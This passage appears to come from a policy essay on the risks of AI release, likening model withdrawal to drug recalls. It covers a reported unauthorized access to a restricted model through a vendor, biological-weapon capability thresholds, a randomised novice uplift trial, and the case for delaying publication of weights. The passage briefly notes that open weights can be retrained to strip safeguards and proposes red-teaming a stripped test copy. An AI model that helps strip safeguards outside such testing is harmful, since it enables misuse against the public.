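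Unauthorized people can also gain access to a restricted model. VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic's restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* (2026) describes a report that outsiders had reached Mythos Preview through a supplier. Anthropic was investigating and had seen no sign that its core systems were affected, and the intruders reportedly hadn't used the model for hacking. Each new partner adds another route by which outsiders might gain access. If every organisation had an independent 0.5% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200.

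A leak of this type is serious but reversible, because the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls or can cut off. Few drugs withdrawn from the market have returned as quickly as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. Anthropic cut off everyone's access to both models after the US export controls of 12 June. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it restored access on 1 July, 19 days later.

### Biological weapons and the novice trial

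The harm from a biological weapon could be hard to manage because most victims would be outsiders, the infection could spread from one victim to the next, and nobody could recall it. AI companies have therefore set thresholds for how much a model can help someone make such a weapon before it needs stronger safeguards.

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known types and a higher one for novel types. In its September 2026 system card, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework similarly distinguished between helping novices create known threats and helping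 experts develop new ones.

The best direct evidence on novices is more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. People who can get good written advice may still lack the practical skill to follow it.

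But the trial tested models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of December 2026. It was also fairly small. Suppose 5% of novices could complete the tasks without AI. With two equal groups, the trial would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if AI raised that share to nearly 20%. And because it studied novices, it provides little evidence about the higher threshold, which concerns what a trained biologist could do with a model's help.

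The trial is therefore a reason to doubt that models of that generation made biological attacks much easier for beginners, but not a good reason to remove safeguards from current models. It would be well worth repeating with the latest models. Without a repeat, a company might restrict useful research for years over a danger that is smaller than it thinks, or release a model that is more dangerous than it thinks.

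### Why published weights can't be recalled

Anthropic could suspend Fable because it controlled access to the model. If it had published the weights, thousands of people might already have had copies that it could not withdraw. Anyone with a copy can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, so e may be close to zero for the people most likely to misuse it. If terfenadine had been like this, anyone who had bought a packet could have kept making perfect copies of the tablets after the FDA ended its approval.

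The developer therefore has to choose before release, when it knows least. Regulators discovered what terfenadine and cisapride did to the heart only after years of use. A new danger in an open-weight model can emerge just as late, but by then the developer can no longer withdraw the model and can only warn people or help potential victims defend themselves.

There are good reasons to publish weights anyway. When Hugging Face was attacked, its defenders could use open models without asking a competitor's permission, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later argued that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Researchers can study and alter an open model, as Kirk and colleagues did to find out how friendlier chatbots affect people. Users who depend on an open model also can't lose it overnight, the way Fable's users lost theirs in June.

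Openness may also reduce correlated failures if people run many different models instead of relying on two or three companies. The gain is smaller if most of those models are modified copies of one original, since they may share its faults. If a similar model is already public, publishing another adds little danger, and only the added risk should count, just as b measures only the additional benefit.

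A company can keep some of these advantages by offering a model on its own servers first and publishing the weights later. Suppose a hidden fault would kill 100 people a year, and the company would discover it after one year. If the model is still only on its servers, the company can stop the harm. If it has already published the weights, and the surviving copies cause 30% as much harm each year for another ten years, 300 more people will die. With a 5% chance that such a fault exists, waiting a year saves 15 lives on average. At $10 million per life, waiting is worthwhile if publishing a year earlier is worth less than $150 million.

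A year on the company's servers would show only how the model behaves with its safeguards in place. Some users will remove those safeguards once the model is published, so before publishing it the company should also ask outside experts to remove them from a test copy and see how much harm it could do.
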